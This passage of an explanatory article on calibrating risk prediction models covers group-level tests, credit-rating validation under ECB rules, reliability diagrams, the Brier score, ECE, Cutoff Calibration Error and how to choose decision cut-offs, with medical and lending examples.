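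Calibration requires each group's observed event rate to equal its mean predicted risk, apart from chance. If every group meets this condition, each rate lies between its group's cut-offs, because the mean prediction does, and the rates rise from one group to the next. Rates can meet these two weaker conditions without matching the mean predictions, as the students' results show. Even when a group's rate matches, errors may cancel within the group, so analysts also examine the whole range of scores.

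### What group size does

A small group's observed event rate can differ widely from its predicted risk through chance alone. In *External validation of the D-PACE score for predicting late high-grade atrioventricular block*, Zuluaga-Monroy, Alvarado Mora and colleagues (2026) tested a points score on 141 Colombian patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. The score predicts a serious failure of the heart's electrical conduction, which often requires a pacemaker, between one and 30 days after the procedure.

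D-PACE assigns points, but its European developers labelled its groups with risks of under 2%, 2% to 5%, and 5% or more. The Colombian researchers also fitted a logistic regression to convert the points into probabilities.

| D-PACE group | Patients | Events | Risk on the label | Risk from the refitted model | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68 | 4 | under 2% | 5.8% | 5.9% | 1.6% to 14.4% |
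| Intermediate | 34 | 3 | 2% to 5% | 18.9% | 8.8% | 1.9% to 23.7% |
| High | 39 | 24 | 5% or more | 52.9% | 61.5% | 44.6% to 76.6% |

The observed event rates rise across the groups, but only the high group's rate falls within the range on its label, which extends to 100%. The refitted model does better partly because the researchers fitted it to these same 141 patients, which guarantees that its predictions add up to the 31 events that occurred.

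In the intermediate group, the refitted model predicts 6.4 events, but 3 occurred. If each of the 34 patients had a risk of 18.9%, the binomial distribution gives a 9% chance of 3 events or fewer. Zuluaga-Monroy and colleagues treat the gap as real and call it "fail-safe" because it would lead doctors to monitor patients too much rather than too little. But the interval around the observed rate contains both the 18.9% prediction and the whole 2% to 5% range on the group's label, so the group is too small to tell which is closer to the true risk.

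If the true risk were half the predicted 18.9%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the error in only 36% of samples of 34 patients. Detecting it in 80% of samples would take about 90 patients per sample.

Larger groups leave less room for chance:

| Group | Cases | Predicted | Observed | 95% interval | Chance of a gap this large in this direction if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
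| D-PACE, intermediate | 34 | 18.9% | 8.8% | 1.9% to 23.7% | 9% |
| Student fitness, women, low | 421 | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% to 0.9% | about 1 in 10²² |
| QRISK3, all women | 1,360,457 | 4.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% to 5.9% | practically none |

Among the 421 women students, a risk of 11.3% would have meant about 48 failures, and none occurred.

The last row comes from Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, which tested QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, on 2.67 million patients from English general practices. Men had a mean predicted ten-year risk of 6.4% and an observed risk of 7.5%. With so many patients, chance cannot explain this gap of 1.1 percentage points, or even one of 0.2.

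Women had 23% more events than predicted. If the model underestimated women's risk by the same proportion at every level, a woman with a predicted risk of 8.1% would have an actual risk of 10%, the British cut-off for high risk. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues still judge the model well calibrated, because predicted and observed risks were close when they divided patients into tenths by predicted risk.

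An analyst can also use the Wilson formula to calculate in advance how many cases a group needs. Showing that a group's risk is below 2% takes about 190 cases, even if none has the event. A group labelled 2% to 5% needs about 800 cases before the interval fits inside that range, even if the observed rate is 3.5%, the middle of the range. In the low D-PACE group, all four events occurred in patients whose new valve went inside an older artificial one, whom the score automatically places in that group. The other 41 patients had no events, but their risk could still be as high as 8.6%.

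### Tests for one group and for all groups

The calculation for the 34 heart patients is a binomial test. The analyst assumes that the predicted risk is right and works out the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the one observed. Many analysts reject the prediction if the p-value is below 5%.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. If ten groups are all perfectly calibrated and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, the chance of rejecting at least one is up to 40%. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test avoids this by combining the groups in one statistic. For each group it computes

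(O − E)² / (n × m × (1 − m)),

where O is the observed number of events, m is the mean predicted risk, n is the number of cases and E = n × m is the expected number of events. The analyst adds up the results and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. On new data, the distribution has as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. On the data used to fit the model, it has two fewer.

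For the credit-card accounts, the four groups contribute 0.9, 2.7, 1.6 and 0.2, a total of 5.3. A well-calibrated model would produce a total at least this large about 26% of the time, so the test does not reject the predictions.

With ten times as many accounts and the same predicted and observed rates, the total would be 53, and the chance of such a result would be less than one in a billion. But the largest gap would still be only 1.7 percentage points, so a lender would have no more reason to distrust the risk groups. In a small sample, however, the test can pass a model whose predictions are twice the true risk. The result also depends on how the analyst forms the groups, usually ten of equal size.

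A p-value depends on both the size of an error and the amount of data, so the gap between the observed and predicted rates, with its interval, is more useful to someone who has to act on the groups. In the moderate credit-card group, the observed rate was 1.2 points above the prediction, with an interval from 0.2 points below the prediction to 2.8 points above it.

### Credit rating grades

Banks compare predicted and observed rates because regulations require it. With their supervisor's permission, European banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. For loans, such a model assigns each borrower to a rating grade, which is a risk group with a stated probability of default (PD) within a year.

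The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its current guide to internal models (ECB, June 2026) explains how it interprets the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation when it assesses these models, but doesn't add to the law. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require these banks to report validation results for all their approved internal models, and to submit the figures for credit models in a standard format.

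Under the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), a bank reports for each grade the PD at the start of the year, the number of customers N, the amount lent or committed to them, the number D who defaulted during the year, and the p-value of a Jeffreys test. It also runs the test on the whole portfolio. The instructions explain how to comply with legally binding ECB decisions but are not themselves binding.

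The Jeffreys test uses the D defaults observed among N borrowers to describe which true default rates are plausible, as a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The p-value is the share of that distribution below the bank's PD, so a small p-value means the true default rate is probably higher than the PD. Treating the moderate credit-card group as a rating grade, with N = 2,186, D = 337 and a PD of 14.2%, gives a p-value of about 5%, which is borderline evidence that the PD is too low.

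The test detects only underestimates of risk. If the low-risk women students were a rating grade, with 0 events in 421 cases and a PD of 11.3%, the p-value would be almost 1 and the grade would pass. This suits a supervisor who worries that banks hold too little capital. The PDs in the test also include legal minimums and deliberate safety margins, so they should often be higher than the observed rates. A lender that sets interest rates from the same PDs would need a test that also detects overestimates.

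The ECB treats ranking as a separate matter. The bank compares the model's current AUC with its AUC when it was first validated.

The Jeffreys test also assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default in the same year, so observed rates vary more from year to year than the test allows for, and it will reject sound default probabilities too often in bad years. The ECB acknowledges that such assumptions matter, especially in small samples, and says it considers this when interpreting the results.

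### When some events go unseen

The observed rate is accurate only if someone records the outcome of every case. Many people leave long studies before the end, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose 100 people enter a ten-year study. Four have the event in the first five years, 46 then move away without having had it, and 4 of the remaining 50 have it in the last five years.

Dividing the 8 events by all 100 people gives 8%, which is too low because some of those who left will have the event later. Excluding everyone who left gives 8/54, or 15%, which is too high because it removes only people without the event. The Kaplan-Meier method multiplies the chances of staying free of the event in each period, which gives 96/100 × 46/50 = 88.3%, so the ten-year risk is 11.7%.

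The Kaplan-Meier estimate of observed risk is right only if the patients who leave have the same later risk as those who stay. Half of the QRISK3 patients had less than 4.4 years of follow-up, and only about 27% had ten years or more. If the patients who left early were mostly young and healthy, the later years of the estimate reflect an older group, and the observed risk for the whole population comes out too high. The distortion would be smaller within a tenth of patients with similar predicted risks, which may be why QRISK3 seems to underestimate risk overall but looks accurate in each tenth. The paper does not test this explanation.

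Missing event records lower the observed rate, sometimes by enough to reverse a conclusion. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues combined records from general practices, hospitals and the death register. In the data used to build the model, 25.6% of cardiovascular events appeared only in the general practice records. If the same share applied to the women in the test data, an analyst with only hospital and death records would find a risk of about 4.3% instead of 5.8%. The model's prediction of 4.7%, which is too low compared with 5.8%, would then look too high.

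Under-reporting is harder to detect when the training and test data come from the same records. In the dosing-error study, the researchers trained the model on reported errors and also tested it against reported errors, so the predicted and observed rates can match however many errors went unreported. If only half of the trials with the event had been identified, the true rate in the "2% to 5%" group would be 5.5%, not the observed 2.7%.

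Closer observation can raise the observed event rate. The Colombian hospital monitored patients' heart rhythm continuously for at least 72 hours, and 7 of the 31 events were brief episodes seen only on the monitor. A hospital with shorter monitoring might have missed them. This can't explain the whole difference from Europe, where 9% to 21% of patients in the high group had the event, compared with 61.5% in Colombia. Even if all seven brief episodes were in the high group, the rate without them would be 44%. Zuluaga-Monroy and colleagues also point out that 30 of the 31 patients with events received a pacemaker, so doctors considered nearly all the events serious.

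Excluding patients after the fact can also change the observed event rate. The researchers left out nine patients who died within 30 days without the event, although no doctor could have identified them when calculating the score. Including them would lower the overall event rate from 22.0% to 20.7%.

Some outcomes depend on judgement. A bank can record a default when its staff consider a borrower unlikely to pay, even if no payment is late. The ECB therefore expects banks to have clear guidelines for such decisions and to check regularly that employees label similar cases consistently. If one office declares defaults earlier than another, the same grade can have different observed default rates in the two offices even though the borrowers are equally risky.

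## How is calibration judged across the whole range of scores?

Analysts look beyond group averages by comparing scores with outcomes along the whole scale. They either plot the comparison in a reliability diagram or summarize it in a single number.

Take an invented set of 2,000 cases, 200 of which have the event. The model gives only four different scores, one in each group.

| Group | Score | Cases | Events predicted | Events observed | Observed rate |
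|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 2%) | 1% | 500 | 5 | 15 | 3% |
| Moderate (2% to 5%) | 4% | 500 | 20 | 20 | 4% |
| High (5% to 10%) | 8% | 500 | 40 | 30 | 6% |
| Very high (10% or more) | 32% | 500 | 160 | 135 | 27% |

The low-risk group has three times as many events as the model predicted, and its event rate is outside the group's range. The two riskiest groups have fewer events than predicted.

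### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed event rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the low group's point is above the diagonal because its score was too low, and the points for the high and very high groups are below it. An overconfident model's curve is typically flatter than the diagonal and crosses it.

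When a model gives only four distinct scores, the analyst can plot the event rate for each one. But most models give nearly every case its own score, and a single case has an event rate of 0 or 1, so the analyst has to pool cases with similar scores.

Calibration is traditionally judged by cutting the scale into bins of equal width, often ten, and plotting each bin's event rate against its mean score. The result can depend heavily on the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew diagrams for 86 daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, the diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins differed drastically. With 10 bins, the curve had a sharp spike near a forecast of 25%, which they attribute to a bin with very few forecasts.

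Equal-width bins also work poorly for rare events. With ten bins, 1,500 of the 2,000 invented cases fall in the bin from 0 to 10%. Their mean score and event rate are both 4.3%, so the point sits on the diagonal and the plot hides the threefold error in the low group. Four bins of 500 cases each reveal it. Bins with equal numbers of cases give more detail where there are many cases, but the top bin can cover a very wide range of scores.

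A smoothed curve shows calibration without dividing the scores into bins. Loess, a common smoother, fits a small regression around each score and gives nearby cases the most weight. Restricted cubic splines, another common method, join several curved pieces without kinks. The CalibrationCurves manual on CRAN, the archive of R packages, applies loess to 500 simulated test cases. The average gap between the curve and the predictions is 4.7 percentage points, and the largest is 8.3 points. At the lowest score, 0.6%, the curve estimates a risk of 5.0%, with an interval from 0 to 17.7%, so it does little to show whether a 2% cut-off is in the right place. The analyst or the software must also choose how many neighbours influence each point.

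### The diagram without a choice of bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a plot, which they call a CORP diagram, of the step function that isotonic regression fits from scores to outcomes, so that the algorithm determines the bins. Analysts had long used isotonic regression to recalibrate scores, but its use for drawing diagrams is recent, according to a follow-up paper, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023).

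One set of forecasts for Niamey came from a European weather model whose probability of rain is the share of its 52 simulations that produce rain. On the CORP diagram, forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 (17% to 38%) form one step with a rain frequency of 12.5%. Forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52 (40% to 81%) form another at 48.1%, so forecasts of 45% and 80% have the same estimated rain frequency.

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the CORP curve was closer to the true curve than binned curves were at every sample size, whether the bins had equal widths or equal numbers of cases. All their simulated forecasts were calibrated, so the true curve always rose, as the method assumes. If the event rate really falls over part of the scale, as it did from "moderate" to "high" in the text model's raw groups, the CORP curve flattens the fall into a step. A fall due to chance should be flattened, but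 an analyst who suspects a real one needs a smoother that allows it.

### Showing uncertainty

The points on a diagram vary by chance, and two kinds of band show by how much. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal. The method is to assume that every score is correct, draw random outcomes from those scores, redraw the curve many times and mark the range that contains, say, 90% of the curves at each score. A curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration, but because the 90% applies to each score separately, a calibrated model's curve can still leave the band in places.

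A confidence band around the estimated curve shows which true event rates are plausible at each score. The band suits risk groups better because a reader can see whether the true risk at a 5% cut-off might be 3% or 9%.

Both bands assume independent cases, so they are too narrow if, for example, one patient appears several times. In small samples they are often so wide that almost any model stays inside a consistency band.

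### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, split it into three parts in 1973. If a model gives score z_j to n_j of the n cases, the event rate among them is r_j and the base rate is r, then

Brier score = Σ n_j (r_j − z_j)²/n − Σ n_j (r_j − r)²/n + r(1 − r).

The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The second, resolution, measures how far the event rates at different scores are from the base rate, so higher is better. The third, uncertainty, is the score of a forecast that gives everyone the base rate, and it doesn't depend on the model.

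For the 2,000 invented cases, each score has a quarter of the cases and the base rate is 10%.

1. Reliability is (0.02² + 0² + 0.02² + 0.05²)/4 = 0.0008.
2. Resolution is (0.07² + 0.06² + 0.04² + 0.17²)/4 = 0.0098.
3. Uncertainty is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0900.
4. The Brier score is 0.0008 − 0.0098 + 0.0900 = 0.081.

Miscalibration makes up only 1% of the score, although one of the four labels is wrong. When the event is rare, an error of a few percentage points is large compared with the risk, but its square is tiny.

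Murphy's formula needs several cases at each score. For models that rarely repeat a score, Dimitriadis and colleagues compare the Brier score before and after isotonic regression. The drop is the miscalibration, and the recalibrated scores' improvement over the base-rate forecast is the discrimination.

| Rain forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
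| European weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression on past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The weather model did worse than a constant forecast, which would have scored 0.244, only because it was miscalibrated. Without miscalibration, it would have scored 0.200. That score is somewhat optimistic because the staircase was fitted to the same 86 days. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would usually get a miscalibration above zero when measured this way.

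Neither the split nor the diagram shows whether cases with the same score have different risks. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common types of case, one with a 90% risk and the other with a 10% risk. If a model gives every case a score of 50%, its only point lies on the diagonal, but 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25 comes from ignoring the difference between the types.

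### A low Brier score with poor calibration

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a low value doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Model for Acute Pesticide Poisoning in the Emergency Department*, predicted death within 14 days for patients at a South Korean hospital. They tested the model on 317 patients, divided into thirds by predicted risk.

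| Group | Patients | Deaths | Mean predicted risk | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 3.9%) | 105 | 0 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium (3.9% to 26.4%) | 107 | 5 | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| High (over 26.4%) | 105 | 46 | 70.3% | 43.8% |

The model predicted about 89 deaths, but 51 patients died. In the high-risk group, the interval around the observed rate runs from 35% to 53%, far below the predicted 70.3%. Yet the paper reports a Brier score of 0.1051 as "indicating excellent calibration", shortly after saying the model systematically overestimated risk in all three groups.

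The model's Brier score of 0.105 is better than the 0.135 that would result from giving every patient the base-rate risk of 16.1% (51 deaths among 317 patients). The base-rate forecast gets the total number of deaths exactly right but doesn't distinguish between patients. The model scores better because it ranks patients well, with an AUC of 0.923. Applying Murphy's formula to the three groups gives a reliability term of 0.025, so miscalibration accounts for roughly a quarter of the model's Brier score.

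All three observed rates lie between their group's cut-offs, so this model would also have passed a check of the ranges alone. The predicted odds are about three times too high in both the medium and high groups, which suggests that changing the intercept could largely correct them. Jeon and colleagues suggest that future studies consider class weights or resampling, which would usually raise the predicted risks further.

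### Expected calibration error

To estimate the expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst usually puts the cases in K bins:

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) × |mean score in bin k − event rate in bin k|.

With ten equal-width bins, the 2,000 invented cases fall into two. The bin from 0 to 10% has 75% of the cases and no gap, and the bin from 30% to 40% has 25% of the cases and a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. With four bins of 500 cases each, the gaps are 2, 0, 2 and 5 points, and the ECE for the same predictions is 0.0225, almost twice as high.

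The number of bins matters as much as their shape. For the ten invented cases that illustrated isotonic regression, the ECE is 0.055 with two equal-width bins, 0.173 with five and 0.397 with one bin per case. Errors can cancel within a bin when there are too few bins. With too many, chance gaps between scores and outcomes look like calibration error, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap and so they add up.

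The inflation is worst for well-calibrated models. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins each time, and the ECE was consistently well above zero. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that the expected squared ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is about K/(6n) for K bins and n cases, if its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 15 bins and 200 cases, this is 0.0125, equivalent to a typical gap of 11 percentage points. With 20,000 cases, the gap is 1.1 points.

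This bias can lead to the wrong choice of calibration method. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression for ten image classifiers. Judged by a more careful estimate of the true error, the standard version with 15 equal-width bins picked the best method for only three classifiers. Another version puts equal numbers of images in each bin and adds bins only while the event rates keep rising from bin to bin. It picked the best method for seven. They found that bins with equal numbers of images were consistently less biased than equal-width bins.

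ECE also gives a gap between score and risk the same weight wherever it occurs. In the invented data, a score of 1% for a risk of 3% counts as much as a score of 8% for a risk of 6%, though only the score of 1% puts cases under the wrong label. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that a dataset's ECE can be below 1/n while its overconfidence, by their own measure, is arbitrarily large. This can happen with only one wrong prediction, if that prediction was nearly certain.

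Nobody can estimate the true ECE without making assumptions. Suppose every score is close to 50%, no two are the same, and half the cases have the event. The risk might be 50% at every score, which makes the ECE almost zero, or it might switch between 0 and 100% at tiny intervals along the scale, which makes the ECE 0.5. If the switches are much closer together than the observed scores, the two populations produce the same kind of data. Chatterjee and Barber state that for any way of estimating the squared ECE of such a model, some population makes the estimate wrong on average by at least 0.125, however many cases there are.

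Real risks rarely vary this erratically, so a careful estimate is still informative. The problem also disappears when a system reports only a few probabilities, such as one per risk group, because there are then many cases for estimating the event rate at each one.

### Cutoff Calibration Error

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure that fits risk groups better. They argue that doctors seldom need to tell a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but do need to know whether a patient is above or below a threshold. Their Cutoff Calibration Error therefore looks at intervals of scores:

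Cutoff Calibration Error = the largest value, over all intervals I, of |E[(Y − S) × 1(S in I)]|.

One measure of calibration compares the predicted and observed numbers of events in each interval of scores. For each interval, the analyst subtracts the predicted number, which is the sum of the scores in the interval, from the observed number and divides by the number of all cases, including those outside the interval. The measure is the largest result, ignoring its sign.

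Instead of trying every interval, the analyst sorts the cases by score and keeps a running total of observed minus predicted events. For the invented data, the total starts at 0 and is +10, +10, 0 and −25 after each successive group. The highest value minus the lowest is 35, and 35/2,000 = 0.0175. This difference comes from the interval between 8% and 32%, which covers everyone above the 5% cut-off. The model predicted 200 events in that interval, and 165 occurred.

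Dividing the measure by a group's share of the cases gives an upper limit on the gap between that group's mean score and its event rate. A group with a quarter of the cases can be off by at most 0.0175/0.25 = 7 points, and the very high group is off by 5. For a group with 2% of the cases, the limit is 87 points, which is too loose to be useful, so small groups need to be checked separately.

How serious a given value is also depends on the event rate. If the predictions add up to the right total, the measure can't exceed that rate. A value of 0.01 is minor when half of all cases have the event, but when 2% do, it means half of the events are misplaced.

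### Why it can be estimated

Cutoff Calibration Error depends on sums over intervals of scores, not on the event rate at a single score. In the example with risks that switch between 0 and 100%, the switches average out over any interval wide enough to contain many cases. The measure does not detect them, which is a fault in principle, but this also allows its true value to be estimated from a sample.

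Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for any population, the estimate from n independent cases is within 22.4/√n of the true value at least 95% of the time. This guarantee is too loose for ordinary samples, since it allows an error of 0.50 with 2,000 cases and needs about 5 million to limit the error to 0.01.

The typical error is much smaller. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the running total behaves like a random walk, and its expected range gives an estimate of roughly

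1.6 × √(average of risk × (1 − risk) / n).

With 2,000 cases and the invented data's mix of risks, this is about 0.01, so an observed value of 0.0175 is slightly above what chance usually produces. The estimate is biased upward, as ECE is, but it requires no choice of bins. The best comparison comes from simulating outcomes from the scores many times, as for a consistency band.

### What it guarantees about decisions

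Suppose a doctor treats everyone with a score of at least τ. If each needless treatment carries a loss of τ and each missed event a loss of 1 − τ, treatment is worthwhile exactly when the true risk is at least τ. Rossellini and colleagues prove that applying an increasing or decreasing function to the scores can lower the average loss by at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error.

With a cut-off of 7%, the invented model recommends treatment for the 500 cases with a score of 8%. Their true rate is 6%, so not treating them would be better. Treating them gives a loss of 470 × 0.07 = 32.9, while not treating them gives a loss of 30 × 0.93 = 27.9. Miscalibration therefore adds a loss of 5 units over 2,000 cases, or 0.0025 per case, which is well below the limit of 2 × 0.0175 = 0.035.

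The proof uses the fact that the loss from a wrong decision at a score is at most the gap between that score and the true risk, because the cut-off lies between them. An increasing map can reverse the doctor's decision only over one interval of scores, and the measure limits the total gap over that interval.

A low ECE gives a stronger guarantee, which covers every possible map from scores to decisions, including many absurd ones. Rossellini and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Risk groups follow the order of the scores, so the weaker guarantee is enough for decisions based on them.

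### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling under this measure

Isotonic regression also has a guarantee. Each step equals the observed event rate among the cases used to fit it, so the only error on new cases comes from chance. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the Cutoff Calibration Error of the recalibrated scores is below 35.4/√n at least 95% of the time. This bound is again far too loose for a hospital with a few thousand patients, but it shows that the error shrinks to zero as the data grow, whatever the shape of the true curve.

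Platt scaling has no such guarantee, because it fits a curve of one fixed shape. In the counterexample by Rossellini and colleagues, the raw scores 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 are equally common, and the rescaled scores stay miscalibrated even with infinite data. They use the version without logits, but simulations by Phelps and colleagues with overly extreme scores showed the same weakness in the logit version.

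Rossellini and colleagues also propose fitting Platt scaling, estimating its Cutoff Calibration Error and, if the error exceeds a tolerance, giving everyone the base rate instead. They suggest a tolerance of 22.4/√n, which the error would rarely exceed when events are rare. In the dosing-error study, with 6,316 validation trials, the tolerance would be 0.28. The error could not have exceeded about 0.045, the base rate, so Platt scaling would have passed however badly it fitted. If the check fails, switching to isotonic regression seems more useful than giving everyone the base rate, which discards the ranking.

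This is consistent with the finding that Platt scaling often does better with few events. The guarantee for isotonic regression applies as the sample grows very large, but at a hospital with 100 events, chance can still distort the fit.

### Two rival measures

Distance from calibration, proposed by Błasiok and colleagues in 2023, is the smallest average change in the scores that would make a model perfectly calibrated. It can be estimated from data, but it is a poor guide to decisions. Rossellini and colleagues show this with a population in which 75% of people are certain to have the event and the rest are certain not to. A model gives 74.9% to everyone who will have the event and 75.1% to everyone who won't. Moving every score 0.1 percentage points to 75% would make the model perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001, but a cut-off of 75% misclassifies everyone.

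The Cutoff Calibration Error of this model is 0.19, because the interval just below 75% contains only people with the event. The example is extreme, but a milder version can occur when many scores cluster around a cut-off. In 100 simulated datasets, Rossellini and colleagues found that a small distance from calibration gave little indication of the losses at a cut-off of 35%, while a small Cutoff Calibration Error was associated with small losses.

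Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, estimates the squared ECE without bins. The analyst sorts the cases by score, subtracts each score from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one, adds up the products and divides by n. Neighbouring cases have almost the same score. If the model is calibrated at that score, their differences are independent and average zero, so the products also average zero. If it gives both cases a score 0.1 too low, the products average 0.1² = 0.01.

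For the ten invented cases, rankECE is −0.11, which gives no sign of miscalibration, while the ECE with five bins was 0.173. Ten cases are too few to prove whether the scores are calibrated. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE, and is close to it unless the true risk jumps up and down many times along the scale.

They also tested it on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Its estimates were closer than binned estimates to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but not for the other two.

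rankECE is a good overall check for a model whose scores will be grouped, but it averages over all the scores, so it doesn't show which cut-off has the problem. The running total used to compute Cutoff Calibration Error identifies the interval with the largest error.

### What to report for grouped scores

All the figures should come from a separate test set. The group table comes first, because it describes the labels that people will use.

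A report should include a reliability diagram with the cut-offs marked, a confidence band and a histogram of the scores. If the cut-offs are 2%, 5% and 10%, the diagram also needs an enlarged view of 0 to about 15%, because all three lie in the bottom-left corner at full scale. An isotonic curve is a sensible default because another analyst with the same data will get the same curve. When there are few events, it helps to add a smoothed curve, since the lowest isotonic step may be exactly zero.

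The calibration intercept and slope show whether a simple correction would help. The Brier score should be reported with the score of the base-rate forecast, and ideally split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. It should not be used on its own as evidence of calibration.

Cutoff Calibration Error is the most suitable single number for groups. It should appear with the base rate, the score interval that produces it and the value that a perfectly calibrated model would produce by chance. Authors who prefer ECE should state the number of cases, the number and type of bins, and its own chance value. Without these details, an ECE of 0.02 could mean a serious error in a large study or no error at all in a small one.

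## Where should the cut-offs lie, and what do people take the labels to mean?

Calibration checks show whether a group's event rate matches its stated range, but not whether 5% was a sensible cut-off between two groups. Whether a cut-off is sensible depends on what people do with the cases in each group and how much harm results when they act needlessly or fail to act.

### Weighing the two errors

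Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to operate on a patient whose risk of having cancer is p. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, on a patient without cancer, and B the benefit of acting rightly, on a patient who has it. Among many such patients, a share p gains B and a share 1 − p loses C, so operating is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C/(C + B).

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a cut-off for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, from the percentage of women who die or suffer severe harm. The paper estimates this at 95% for women whose cancer is missed at first, 15% for women whose cancer is treated promptly, 5% for women who have a needless operation, and 0% for women with a benign tumour and no operation. The benefit of prompt treatment, B, is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the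 harm of a needless operation, C, is 5, so the cut-off is C/(B + C) = 5/85, or about 6%.

They also report how many cancers ADNEX finds at different cut-offs, in data where 41% of the tumours were malignant. Multiplying those results by the harm assigned to each type of error gives the expected harm per 1,000 women.

| Policy | Missed cancers | Needless operations | Women who die or suffer severe harm |
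|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 0 | 590 | 91 |
| Operate above 6% | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| Operate above 10% | 12 | 177 | 80 |
| Operate above 20% | 29 | 118 | 90 |
| Operate above 31% | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| Operate above 50% | 98 | 59 | 143 |
| Operate on no one | 410 | 0 | 390 |

The 31% cut-off classifies the most women correctly but does more harm than operating on everyone, because counting errors gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless operation. The harm hardly changes for cut-offs between 6% and 10%, so one based on rough estimates of the harm from each kind of error can still work well.

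The rule compares a probability with a ratio of losses, so it needs calibrated scores, or at least the raw score that corresponds to the cut-off. The raw score is enough when the calibration map is increasing, because such a map changes the value of the cut-off but not which cases fall above it.

Different actions need different cut-offs. Wynants and colleagues would set a higher cut-off for surgery than for a scan, and a higher one where long waiting lists mean that needless referrals delay other patients. Using a cut-off of 6% means accepting about 16 needless operations for each cancer found. A more cautious patient might accept 99, which corresponds to a cut-off of 1%.

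In lending, the costs also differ from one case to the next. Oliveira multiplies the probability of default by the amount at stake and the share of it the lender would lose. Suppose reviewing a sound account wastes $50. If reviewing a bad account saves $450, the cut-off is 10%, and if it saves $4,950, the cut-off is 1%. Using the same risk groups for accounts with small and large potential savings would send some of them to the wrong queue.

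Any cut-off implies how many needless actions are worth taking to catch one event, even if it was chosen without considering this. The 2%, 5% and 10% cut-offs in the dosing-error study suit actions worth up to 49, 19 and 9 needless uses, respectively, for each event caught. Many medical papers choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For calibrated scores, that cut-off is the base rate, r. Flagging one more case with risk p raises sensitivity in proportion to p/r and lowers specificity in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − r), and the gain is larger only when p is above r. Choosing this cut-off therefore treats each event caught as worth 1.4 needless actions when the base rate is 41%, and 25 when it is 3.8%, whatever the action is.

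### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit turns the same weighing into a score for a model. If people act on every case above a cut-off t, then

net benefit = (true positives)/N − (false positives)/N × t/(1 − t),

where N is the number of cases, true positives are cases above the cut-off that have the event, and false positives are cases above it that do not. The factor t/(1 − t) is the ratio C/B that makes t the right cut-off. At 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless actions cancel out one correct one. A net benefit of 0.05 is worth as much as 5 correct actions per 100 cases and no needless ones.

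Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero. Acting on everyone has a positive net benefit when the threshold t is below the base rate and a negative one when t is above it. A decision curve plots net benefit against t for a model and for these two policies. The model is useful only where its curve is above the other two.

The ovarian data in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* show how miscalibration affects the net benefit curve. Of the 674 women in the test set, 140 had a malignant tumour. At a cut-off of 50%, the models trained on rebalanced data flagged about 101 of these women and about 128 women with benign tumours. A needless referral counts as much as a detected cancer at this cut-off, so the net benefit was about (101 − 128)/674 = −0.04. The models trained on the original data flagged about 42 women with malignant tumours and 21 with benign ones,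 for a net benefit of +0.03.

The rebalanced models' curves were below zero at every cut-off from 30% up, because rebalancing shifts the scores so that a score of 30% corresponds to a real risk of only about 9%. Doctors who chose a 30% cut-off because they would accept 2.3 needless referrals per cancer would be making almost ten per cancer among patients scoring close to the cut-off.

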